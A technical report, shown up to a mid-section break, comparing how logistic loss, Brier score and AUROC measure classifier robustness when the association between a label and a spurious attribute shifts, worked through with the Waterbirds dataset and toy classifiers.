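# Logistic loss, Brier score and AUROC as measures of classifier robustness when P(Y|V) changes

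## The setting: a label, a correlated attribute and three measures

A classifier is a program that predicts a label from an input after training on labelled examples. Developers usually test it on new examples from the same source as the training data, which can overstate how well it performs on data from other sources. Robustness is the extent to which a classifier maintains its performance when the test examples come from a different source. In one much-studied kind of change, the input has an attribute that is correlated with the label in training, but the correlation is weaker or reversed at test time.

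A standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its images show birds cut from one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. A classifier can do well on the training images by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify a gull in a forest. The background is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training only through an association that need not hold elsewhere.

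How bad the failure looks depends on the measure. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) define robustness in terms of logistic loss but plot their main results in AUROC. They report logistic loss and the Brier score in an appendix, where they reach the same conclusions. The three measures need not agree, because they respond to different features of a classifier's output and can rank the same classifiers differently.

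### The causal graph and the family of test distributions

Y is the label (1 for a waterbird, 0 for a landbird), V is the attribute (1 for a water background, 0 for land) and X is the photograph. The classifier receives only X. The training data often includes V as metadata, but V is often missing at test time.

Makar and colleagues assume that Y and V together generate X. Neither Y nor V causes the other (moving a gull into a forest does not change its species), but they are correlated through some third factor, such as where the photographer worked. The graph also includes X\*, the part of the input that depends only on Y, such as a bird's body shape and plumage. Y affects X only through X\*, and some function, unknown in advance, recovers X\* exactly from X. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls prediction in such a graph anti-causal,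 since the label produces the input. It calls an association between Y and V purely spurious if, given V, the part of the input that V does not affect contains all the information X has about Y.

The source distribution is the one that supplies the training data, and the target distribution is the one that supplies the test data. In the family that Makar and colleagues study, every target distribution has the form

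P_t(X, X\*, V, Y) = P(X | X\*, V) · P(X\* | Y) · P(Y) · P_t(V | Y)

Only the last factor, how often each kind of bird appears in front of each background, varies from one member to the next. The appearance of the birds and backgrounds stays the same, as does the share of waterbirds.

P(Y) is held fixed because, as Veitch and colleagues point out, a change in P(Y) alters a classifier's expected loss even when there is no spurious association. For example, a classifier that is better on waterbirds than on landbirds will improve on a test set with more waterbirds, for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

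If a classifier's output depends only on X\*, the joint distribution of its output and Y is determined by P(X\*|Y) and P(Y). Both are constant across the family, so the classifier's expected loss is constant too. A classifier whose expected loss is constant across the family is called risk-invariant. Makar and colleagues also prove that the best risk-invariant classifier is the Bayes classifier (the one that outputs the true probability of Y = 1 given X) for the member of the family in which Y and V are independent.

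In the bird experiments, a single number, ρ, indexes the test sets. It is the common value of P(Y=1|V=1) and P(Y=0|V=0). At ρ = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird. At ρ = 0.9 the background indicates the correct label nine times in ten, and at ρ = 0.1 it indicates the wrong label nine times in ten. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, and the two backgrounds are too, then ρ also equals P(V=1|Y=1), so a change in P(V|Y) is equivalent to a change in P(Y|V). At ρ = 0.5 half of all labels must be 1, so ρ can vary over its whole range with P(Y) fixed only if the classes are balanced.

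The two values of Y and the two values of V make four cells:

| Cell | Type | Share of test set | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | aligned | ρ/2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Landbird on land | aligned | ρ/2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | (1−ρ)/2 | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | (1−ρ)/2 | 5% | 25% | 45% |

Aligned examples are those in which V agrees with Y as the training correlation suggests. Some benchmark papers, including *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), use the terms majority and minority groups instead. These terms fit the training set but become confusing at ρ = 0.1, where the "minority" makes up 90% of the data.

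### Why this is not plain label shift

The term "label shift" already has a standard meaning, so this report does not use it for changes in P(Y|V). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) held fixed. In the paper's example, a pneumonia outbreak makes many more patients ill, but the X-rays of ill patients look the same as before.

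With the birds it is nearly the other way round. P(Y) stays fixed and P(X|Y) moves, because

P(X | Y) = P(X | Y, V=1) · P(V=1 | Y) + P(X | Y, V=0) · P(V=0 | Y)

and the weights on the two terms are exactly what the shift changes. At ρ = 0.9, nine in ten waterbird photographs show water. At ρ = 0.1, one in ten does. The population of waterbird photographs is simply a different one.

Covariate shift, the other textbook assumption, also fails here because it requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) treats the pair (Y, V) as a single four-valued label. P(X|Y,V) is then constant and only P(Y,V) changes, which is the label-shift assumption applied to the pair. "Label shift" in the title of a paper on spurious correlations may well have this expanded sense.

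*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) compares the log-odds of Y = 1 given X in the source and in the target. The difference is zero under covariate shift, the same constant for every input under plain label shift, and dependent on the group when the association between group and label can change. In the symmetric setting with ρ, a water background adds ln(ρ/(1−ρ)) to the log-odds that the bird is a waterbird, and a land background subtracts the same amount. Changing ρ from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore lowers the correct log-odds by 4.39 for every photograph with water and raises them by 4.39 for every photograph with land, so adding the same constant to every output's log-odds cannot correct both.

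*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) calls much the same shift "correlation shift", and *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls it "conditional probability shift". *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls it "provenance shift", where the attribute is the source a record came from. The definitions differ in what else may change. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, let P(Y) change along with the association. The phrase "a change in P(Y|V)" is clumsier than these names but harder to misread.

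### Logistic loss, the Brier score and AUROC

Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to Y = 1 for one photograph, and y the true label.

Logistic loss, also known as log loss or cross-entropy, is

−[y ln p + (1−y) ln(1−p)]

averaged over the test set. An output of 0.9 costs 0.105 if the bird is a waterbird and 2.303 if it is a landbird. The loss has no ceiling: an output of exactly 1 for a landbird costs infinity.

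The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². The same output of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the bird is a waterbird and 0.81 if it is not. The squared error of a single prediction is at most 1. For both losses, lower is better.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives as the decision threshold varies. The area has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half:

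AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two scores. If two waterbirds score 0.9 and 0.4 and two landbirds score 0.6 and 0.4, the four pairs contribute 1, 1, 0 and ½, and the AUROC is 2.5/4 = 0.625. Higher is better; 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

Logistic loss and Brier score can be computed for a single photograph, but AUROC can be computed only for a whole test set because it compares each positive with every negative. AUROC uses only the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extremely high risk seem safe, but it would not change the AUROC.

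Under plain label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed, so AUROC does not depend on the class balance, whereas the two losses do. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, include this property of AUROC in their table of metrics and add that it covers only a change in class mix. When P(Y|V) changes, the scores within each class can change too, and so can AUROC.

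Calibration and proper scoring separate the losses from AUROC. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of all photographs with an output of 0.7 show waterbirds. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, and it is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly.

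If 70% of a set of photographs show waterbirds, reporting a probability of 0.7 for each gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected logistic loss of 0.61, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and 0.76. Both measures are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimises their expected value. The absolute error |p − y| lacks this property. Its expected value is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so it rewards false certainty. Van Calster and colleagues class AUROC as semi-proper, because the true probabilities achieve the best expected value but so do any other predictions that preserve their order.

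Baygin and colleagues compared the three measures in a simulation. They took 5,000 cases with known true probabilities and made two distorted versions of the predictions, one with all log-odds halved (underconfident) and one with all log-odds doubled (overconfident).

| Predictions | AUROC | Logistic loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds halved | 0.825 | 0.519 | 0.170 |
| True probabilities | 0.825 | 0.477 | 0.157 |
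| Log-odds doubled | 0.825 | 0.547 | 0.168 |

The distortion does not change AUROC. Logistic loss and the Brier score both rank the true probabilities first, but logistic loss ranks the underconfident version second, while the Brier score ranks the overconfident version second by a small margin. Two strictly proper rules can therefore give different rankings on a single test set, even without distribution shift.

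### Three toy classifiers

We can compute everything exactly in a small artificial version of the bird problem. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and so are the two backgrounds. X\* is 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and 0 if it looks like a landbird, and it agrees with Y 80% of the time whatever the background. The input X consists of X\* and V. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a factorisation of the same form and calls the stable part the core features, a term that also suits X\*.

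Classifier C (core only) does not use the background and outputs 0.8 when X\* = 1 and 0.2 when X\* = 0. These are the true frequencies of waterbirds given X\* at every value of ρ, so C is always calibrated. It is also the Bayes classifier for ρ = 0.5.

Classifier O (overconfident core) uses the same information as C but outputs more extreme probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01. Like C, it is right 80% of the time, but its probabilities imply 99%. Since its output depends only on X\*, O is as risk-invariant as C.

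Classifier M (mixed) is the Bayes classifier for ρ = 0.9 and uses both the bird and the background. Of 1,000 photographs at ρ = 0.9, 450 show a waterbird on water and 50 show a landbird on water. The bird looks like a waterbird in 360 of the 450 and 10 of the 50, so for these photographs M outputs a waterbird probability of 360/370 = 0.973. The bird looks like a landbird in the remaining 90 and 40, for which M outputs 90/130 = 0.692. The two outputs for land backgrounds follow by symmetry.

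| Bird looks like | Background | C | O | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.973 |
| Landbird | Water | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.692 |
| Waterbird | Land | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.308 |
| Landbird | Land | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.027 |

When the bird's appearance and the background indicate different labels, M predicts the label indicated by the background. This is the correct policy at ρ = 0.9, where the background is right 90% of the time and the bird's appearance only 80%. In this respect the toy problem is harsher than the setting Makar and colleagues have in mind, where the core features alone could in principle do as well as any classifier on the source distribution. Here the shortcut contains information that X\* lacks, so a classifier that ignores it performs worse on the source distribution. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a "spurious" feature can be useful prior evidence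 when the input is ambiguous, as long as the association still holds.

At ρ = 0.1, M's output no longer matches the true frequency of waterbirds. Of 1,000 photographs, 50 now show a waterbird on water and 450 show a landbird on water. The bird looks like a waterbird in 40 of the 50 and in 90 of the 450. The true frequency of waterbirds among these 130 photographs is 0.308, but M still outputs 0.973 for each of them.

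## How logistic loss and the Brier score respond when P(Y|V) changes

M gives the same photograph the same probability at every ρ, so its average loss within each cell stays the same and only the sizes of the cells change. This makes a fixed classifier's expected logistic loss and Brier score easy to predict across the family of test sets.

### Expected loss is a straight line in ρ

Let L(y,v) be a classifier's average loss on the cell with Y = y and V = v. Averaging within each cell first, and then across the cells, gives

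expected loss = Σ P(Y=y, V=v) · L(y,v)

where the sum runs over the four cells. L(y,v) depends only on the classifier and on P(X|Y,V), which stays fixed, so the cell losses are constants and the shift moves only their weights. In the symmetric test sets the aligned cells have a total weight of ρ and the conflicting cells 1−ρ. If A is the mean loss of the two aligned cells and B the mean loss of the two conflicting cells, then

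expected loss = ρA + (1−ρ)B = B − (B−A)ρ

Logistic loss and the Brier score change linearly with P(Y|V), as does any measure that averages a score over individual examples, including accuracy. AUROC needs separate treatment because it compares examples in pairs.

For M, take the waterbirds on water. M gives 80% of them a probability of 0.973, at a logistic loss of 0.027, and the other 20% a probability of 0.692, at a loss of 0.368. The cell average is 0.095. Of the waterbirds on land, 80% get 0.308 (a loss of 1.179) and 20% get 0.027 (a loss of 3.611), for an average of 1.665. The landbird cells have the same two averages by symmetry. The same steps with squared errors give 0.020 and 0.573, so

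M's logistic loss = 1.665 − 1.570ρ

M's Brier score = 0.573 − 0.553ρ

| Classifier | Logistic loss, ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 | Brier score, ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.252 | 0.880 | 1.508 | 0.075 | 0.296 | 0.517 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| O | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

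The last row is a useful baseline because answering 0.5 to everything requires no knowledge of birds. M does worse than this baseline on logistic loss when ρ is below 0.62, and on the Brier score when ρ is below 0.58. M always predicts the label that the background indicates, so its accuracy is exactly ρ. At ρ = 0.6, M is right 60% of the time, but its logistic loss of 0.723 is worse than the baseline's, while its Brier score of 0.241 is slightly better.

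Because logistic loss changes linearly with ρ, its average over several test sets equals the loss at their average ρ. For example, M's losses at ρ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.880, which is the loss at ρ = 0.5. A sweep from 0.5 to 0.9 averages 0.566, the loss at 0.7. Apart from sampling noise, the losses at the two ends of a sweep determine all the losses in between, and the worst loss is always at one of the ends. Intermediate test sets are still useful as a check, because if the points depart from a line by more than noise, something other than P(V|Y) has changed.

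*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses the same indexing for squared error, with the share of minority examples in place of 1−ρ. A share of 0 gives the majority risk, 1 the minority risk and ½ the average risk. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes shifts as changes in log-odds. M's line is straight when plotted against the probability ρ, but becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends when plotted against the log-odds of ρ. In the paper's more general setting, with several shifting variables, finding the worst shift is a non-convex problem.

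#### Estimating the line from source data

A source sample with examples in every cell is enough to estimate the four cell losses, and reweighting the cells gives the loss at any other ρ without data from the target distribution. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) generalize this idea into an evaluation method. The user names the variables whose distribution stays fixed (here Y) and the variables whose distribution may vary given the fixed ones (here V). The method then finds the subsample of a chosen size with the highest average loss.

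For M and a source at ρ = 0.9, the worst half of the data contains all the conflicting photographs and is otherwise aligned, which is equivalent to ρ = 0.8 and gives a logistic loss of 0.409. The worst fifth is equivalent to ρ = 0.5. A subsample of a tenth or less can consist entirely of conflicting photographs, with a loss of 1.665. Thams and colleagues object that such subsamples can be implausible. In their example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and in the worst 20% subsample every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does. They prefer to bound the change in the testing rates directly. When the loss is a straight line in ρ, this means choosing the range of ρ to consider, which requires knowledge of the application.

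The scarcity of conflicting examples limits reweighting in practice. To imitate ρ = 0.1 with data from ρ = 0.9, each conflicting photograph must have a weight of 9. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports that only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. In a held-out sample with the same mix, only about 1% of the images could be used to estimate the loss for that cell, which is one of the two that determine the conflicting end of the line. If a cell is empty, reweighting cannot recover its loss.

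#### What the slope measures

The slope B−A is the extra loss on conflicting examples and a natural measure of reliance on V. It is zero for C and O, but a classifier can have zero slope and still use V. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.65 or 0.35 on water and 0.95 or 0.05 on land, with the higher number whenever the bird looks like a waterbird. Its Brier score is 0.1825 in all four cells, so it is risk-invariant by that measure, although its output depends on the background. Its logistic loss is 0.555 on water and 0.640 on land for both kinds of bird. This loss is also flat in ρ, because half of the photographs in every symmetric test set show water. But if both kinds of bird moved to land, the logistic loss would rise even though P(Y) stayed fixed. A sweep over ρ follows only one path through the family that Makar and colleagues define, and a loss that is flat along that path can vary elsewhere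 in the family.

Makar and colleagues also bound the rise in loss using the classifier's internal representation. They compare the representation's distributions on the two backgrounds when Y and V are independent. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen class. If this discrepancy is at most τ, the loss on any target distribution exceeds the loss under independence by less than 2τ. The proof assumes that Y is an exact function of the representation and that the loss meets a technical condition. The first assumption is false for the toy birds, because a bird's appearance matches its species only 80% of the time.

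### Calibration and refinement

M's loss rises as ρ falls because its probabilities become wrong. Proper scoring rules make it possible to calculate how much of the loss comes from this error.

Suppose the true probability is q and the classifier predicts p. The expected logistic loss is −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p), and its derivative with respect to p is (p−q)/(p(1−p)). The expected Brier score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², and its derivative is 2(p−q). Both derivatives are negative for p below q and positive for p above q, so each expected loss has its only minimum at p = q, which makes both measures strictly proper. They remain strictly proper when summed over a test set, as Byrne shows in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2016), whereas AUROC in general is not proper.

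The cost of misreporting is the expected loss at p minus the expected loss at q. For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p−q)² + q(1−q). The cost is therefore the squared distance (p−q)², and q(1−q) is left over even for an honest report. For logistic loss the cost is

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the remainder is the entropy H(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q). When 70% of photographs show waterbirds and the report is 0.9, the Brier score of 0.25 splits into 0.04 for misreporting and 0.21 for the uncertainty itself. The logistic loss of 0.76 splits into 0.15 and 0.61.

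To apply this to a whole test set, group the examples by score, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does for the Brier score. Let w be the share of examples with score p, and q the true frequency of Y = 1 among them. Summing over the scores gives

Brier score = Σ w(p−q)² + Σ w·q(1−q)

logistic loss = Σ w·KL(q‖p) + Σ w·H(q)

In each equation, the sum containing p is the calibration term, and the sum containing only q is the refinement term. The calibration term is zero if every score matches its frequency. The refinement term is low if the scores separate the examples into groups that are nearly all waterbirds or nearly all landbirds.

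The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the split of the Brier score into calibration error and refinement to Sanders (1963), and credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with the general version. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves the split for every proper scoring rule and describes refinement as the minimal score for a given grouping. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes refinement as the lowest loss that any remapping of the scores can reach, and calibration error as the loss that the best remapping removes.

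For M, the terms are as follows (rounding makes some rows differ by 0.001).

| ρ | Logistic loss | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.252 | 0 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.566 | 0.119 | 0.447 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.296 | 0.136 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 1.194 | 0.747 | 0.447 | 0.407 | 0.264 | 0.143 |
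| 0.1 | 1.508 | 1.256 | 0.252 | 0.517 | 0.443 | 0.075 |

At ρ = 0.5, M's refinement equals C's entire loss. M has four distinct scores, one for each combination of appearance and background. Because the background is uninformative, the true frequency of waterbirds is 0.8 for the scores given to birds that look like waterbirds and 0.2 for the other scores. Replacing M's scores with these frequencies turns M into C, so all of M's excess loss over C is miscalibration, 0.380 in logistic loss and 0.136 in Brier score. M's scores retain the information about appearance but also depend on a relationship between background and bird type that no longer holds.

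At ρ = 0.1, refinement is back at its source value, because a background that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the user knows which. M's total loss is highest there because of calibration alone. M's output is now off by 0.665 for every photograph, and 0.665² is the 0.443 in the table. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) gives the general formula. If a predictor is optimal on the source, its excess Brier score on the target is the average squared gap between the source's and the target's values of P(Y=1|X). Refinement and calibration both curve with ρ, even though their sum is a straight line.

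The components of the Brier score can also change while the total stays the same. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits refinement further, into the uncertainty that remains given all of X and a grouping term for the information that the classifier discards when it maps X to a score. C's Brier score is 0.160 at every ρ. At ρ = 0.5 all of that is irreducible, because the background adds no information. At ρ = 0.9 only 0.075 is irreducible, and the other 0.085 comes from ignoring the background. C therefore scores the same on both test sets, but relative to the best possible classifier it is much worse on the source.

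Attributing M's excess loss to miscalibration depends on allowing any remapping of scores, including ones that reverse their order. At ρ = 0.5, M's scores of 0.027, 0.308, 0.692 and 0.973 have true frequencies of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses a split that permits only non-decreasing remappings. For M, this pools the two middle scores at 0.5, which raises the Brier score after recalibration from 0.160 to 0.205. By this definition, M's miscalibration shrinks to 0.091, and M discriminates less well than C. Both splits are legitimate, but a paper that reports "calibration error" under a shift in P(Y|V) should specify which one it uses, because an unstable background can easily put the scores in the wrong order.

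### Bounded and unbounded penalties

Both losses are minimized in expectation when p = q, but they penalize errors differently. As the derivatives above show, the Brier penalty for a given gap between p and q is the same at every level of q. The derivative of logistic loss divides that gap by p(1−p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1, so logistic loss penalizes the same gap more heavily there.

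Raising the output for a landbird from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the logistic loss from 2.30 to 4.61 and the squared error from 0.81 to 0.98. Each additional nine adds 2.30 to the logistic loss and almost nothing to the squared error. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes log loss as more sensitive to tail risks. The effect appears in O even without a shift. Miscalibration accounts for 46% of O's logistic loss but only 18% of its Brier score, and O does worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 on logistic loss but better on the Brier score.

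Under a shift in P(Y|V), the confident errors gather in the conflicting cells. A fifth of the conflicting photographs have both a misleading background and a misleading appearance, and M gives their true label a probability of 0.027. This fifth contributes 43% of M's logistic loss in those cells and 33% of its Brier score. M is a fairly modest classifier, though, since it is calibrated on the source. A more confident version separates the measures further. Tripling all of M's log-odds changes no predicted label and no ordering of the photographs, yet it has these effects:

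| | Logistic loss, ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.1 | Brier score, ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.252 | 1.508 | 0.075 | 0.517 |
| M with tripled log-odds | 0.432 | 3.749 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

The slope of the logistic line grows from 1.57 to 4.15, and that of the Brier line from 0.55 to 0.87, even though both versions of the classifier rely equally on the background when choosing a label. The slope therefore measures, in effect, reliance on V multiplied by confidence, and confidence can increase the logistic slope without limit. A steep logistic line may mean that the classifier relies heavily on V, or that it relies on V only mildly but is overconfident. The Brier slope has the same ambiguity, but it cannot exceed 1.

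Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have an ordinary Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin's. But their mean logarithmic score is infinite, against 0.587 for Trinity's, because a single outcome that was given probability zero and then occurs makes the mean infinite. Whether this is a defect of the rule or of the forecaster is a value judgment. A forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen has made a qualitatively worse mistake than one who said 1%, and someone who may stake a great deal on such a forecast will want a measure that reflects this.

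Most software avoids infinite loss by clipping, which replaces every probability below some small ε with ε and every probability above 1−ε with 1−ε, so that no example's loss exceeds −ln ε. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* uses ε = 10⁻¹², which caps the loss at 27.6. Clipping keeps the average finite but makes it depend on ε. For example, a classifier that uses only the bird and outputs 1 or 0 is wrong 20% of the time, so its clipped logistic loss is 5.53 with ε = 10⁻¹² and 1.38 with ε = 10⁻³, while its Brier score is 0.2 either way. The clipped loss is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because it is the same for a report of ε as for any smaller one.

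Whether a loss is bounded also affects how well it can be estimated from a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, restrict their alarm system to bounded losses. They point out that for an unbounded loss, one cannot tell from a sample how far its average is from the true one without further assumptions about the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts the mean of 1,000 independent examples within 0.043 of the true value with 95% confidence. For 56 examples, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, the margin is 0.18. Logistic loss with probabilities clipped at 10⁻¹² has a range 27.6 times as wide, so its margin for 1,000 examples is 1.19, which is larger than M's loss at ρ = 0.5. These are worst-case margins, and real ones are usually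 narrower, but a few conflicting examples with extreme outputs still make the logistic line noisy at the end that matters for robustness.

### When one classifier has lower loss under every shift

M has a lower loss than C on the source but a higher loss at ρ = 0.5. Their losses are equal at ρ = 0.742 for logistic loss and ρ = 0.746 for the Brier score, so the choice between M and C depends on the target. For some other pairs of classifiers, the same choice is right for every target, and the cell losses are enough to identify these pairs.

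For a single classifier, the worst case is easy to find. With P(Y) fixed, the shift can choose the mix of backgrounds separately for waterbirds and for landbirds. The average loss within a class is a weighted average of its two cell losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worse cell. The worst expected loss is therefore

Σ P(Y=y) · max over v of L(y,v)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* uses a larger family, which allows any mixture of the cells and so lets P(Y) change too. The worst case in that family is the largest cell loss. If landbirds on water have a loss of 2, waterbirds on land a loss of 1 and the aligned cells less than either, the worst case is 2 in the larger family and 1.5 with balanced, fixed classes. Worst-group loss, which is usually the main figure reported, therefore overstates how much harm a change in P(V|Y) alone can do. *Correct-N-Contrast*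 (2022) takes the maximum within each class, as here. It bounds the gap between that maximum and the class's average loss by a multiple of the distance between the internal representations of the class's two groups, plus a term for sampling error.

Comparing two classifiers' worst cases is not enough to establish that one always wins. C's worst logistic loss is 0.500 and M's is 1.665, yet M wins whenever ρ is above 0.742. The comparison has to use the differences cell by cell. Let D(y,v) be classifier F's loss minus classifier G's loss in a cell. The difference in expected loss is again a weighted average, so the same argument applies to it. F has a lower expected loss than G for every P(V|Y), at the given P(Y), exactly when

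Σ P(Y=y) · max over v of D(y,v) < 0

C beats O by this test because its logistic loss is 0.429 lower and its Brier score is 0.036 lower in every cell. Neither C nor M beats the other, because C's logistic loss is 0.405 higher than M's in the aligned cells and 1.165 lower in the conflicting ones.

F need not be better in every cell. Suppose the classes are balanced and D is −0.3 for waterbirds on water, −0.2 for waterbirds on land, −0.1 for landbirds on land and +0.1 for landbirds on water. The sum is ½(−0.2) + ½(0.1) = −0.05, so F is better under every association between bird and background, although it is worse on landbirds on water. The guarantee holds only for the P(Y) in the formula. If waterbirds made up 30% of the photographs instead of half, the sum would be 0.3(−0.2) + 0.7(0.1) = +0.01, and G would be better on a test set with every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

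A sweep over ρ tests a weaker condition than this. To beat G at every ρ, F only has to be better on average over the two aligned cells and on average over the two conflicting cells. If F is much better than G on water and slightly worse on land, for both kinds of bird, it beats G at every ρ but does worse than G on a test set in which nearly all the photographs show land.

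## How AUROC responds when P(Y|V) changes

Logistic loss and the Brier score are averages over single photographs, so they change linearly with the proportions of the four cells. AUROC is an average over pairs of photographs, one of a waterbird and one of a landbird. The shift changes the mix of photographs within both classes, so AUROC changes quadratically.

C gives a random waterbird a score of 0.8 with probability 0.8 and a score of 0.2 otherwise. It gives a random landbird a score of 0.2 with probability 0.8 and a score of 0.8 otherwise. The waterbird therefore outscores the landbird in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%. Counting each tie as a half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. This calculation doesn't involve the background, so C's AUROC stays at 0.8 for every ρ. O puts every pair in the same order as C, so its AUROC also stays at 0.8.

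### Two invariances and their limits

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change under any strictly increasing transformation of them. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give this as one reason for its popularity. This invariance is useful when P(Y|V) changes. Tripling M's log-odds steepens its logistic line but leaves its AUROC unchanged, so with AUROC we cannot mistake overconfidence for reliance on the background.

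Plain label shift also leaves AUROC unchanged, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Researchers debated how far one can rely on this invariance in the journal *Machine Learning*. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that ROC analysis may mispredict performance if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, defended the invariance for domains where the label causes the input, as an infection causes symptoms.

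But Fawcett and Flach conceded the point about subclasses. In their example of mobile phone fraud, the legitimate users include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies. If one of these groups grows faster than the others, the typical behaviour of a legitimate user changes, and the true and false positive rates can change too. Waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land are also subclasses, so both sides of the exchange agree that the invariance fails here.

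AUROC depends on P(V|Y), not on P(Y|V). Suppose 90% of waterbirds appear on water and 90% of landbirds on land, and the share of photographs showing waterbirds falls from half to a tenth. By Bayes' rule, P(Y=1|V=1) drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but M's AUROC stays at 0.954 because the mix of backgrounds within each class does not change. When P(Y) is fixed, as in the family of test sets indexed by ρ, any change in P(Y|V) implies a change in P(V|Y), so AUROC can change.

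### The four comparisons behind one AUROC

Let A(v,v′) be the probability that a random waterbird on background v outscores a random landbird on background v′, with ties counting one half. AUROC draws the two birds independently. The waterbird has background v with probability P(V=v|Y=1), and the landbird has background v′ with probability P(V=v′|Y=0). Therefore

AUROC = Σ P(V=v | Y=1) · P(V=v′ | Y=0) · A(v,v′)

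where the sum runs over the four combinations of backgrounds. Each A(v,v′) depends only on the classifier and P(X|Y,V), so all four are constants and only their weights change. Two of the terms compare birds on the same background, and the other two compare birds on different backgrounds.

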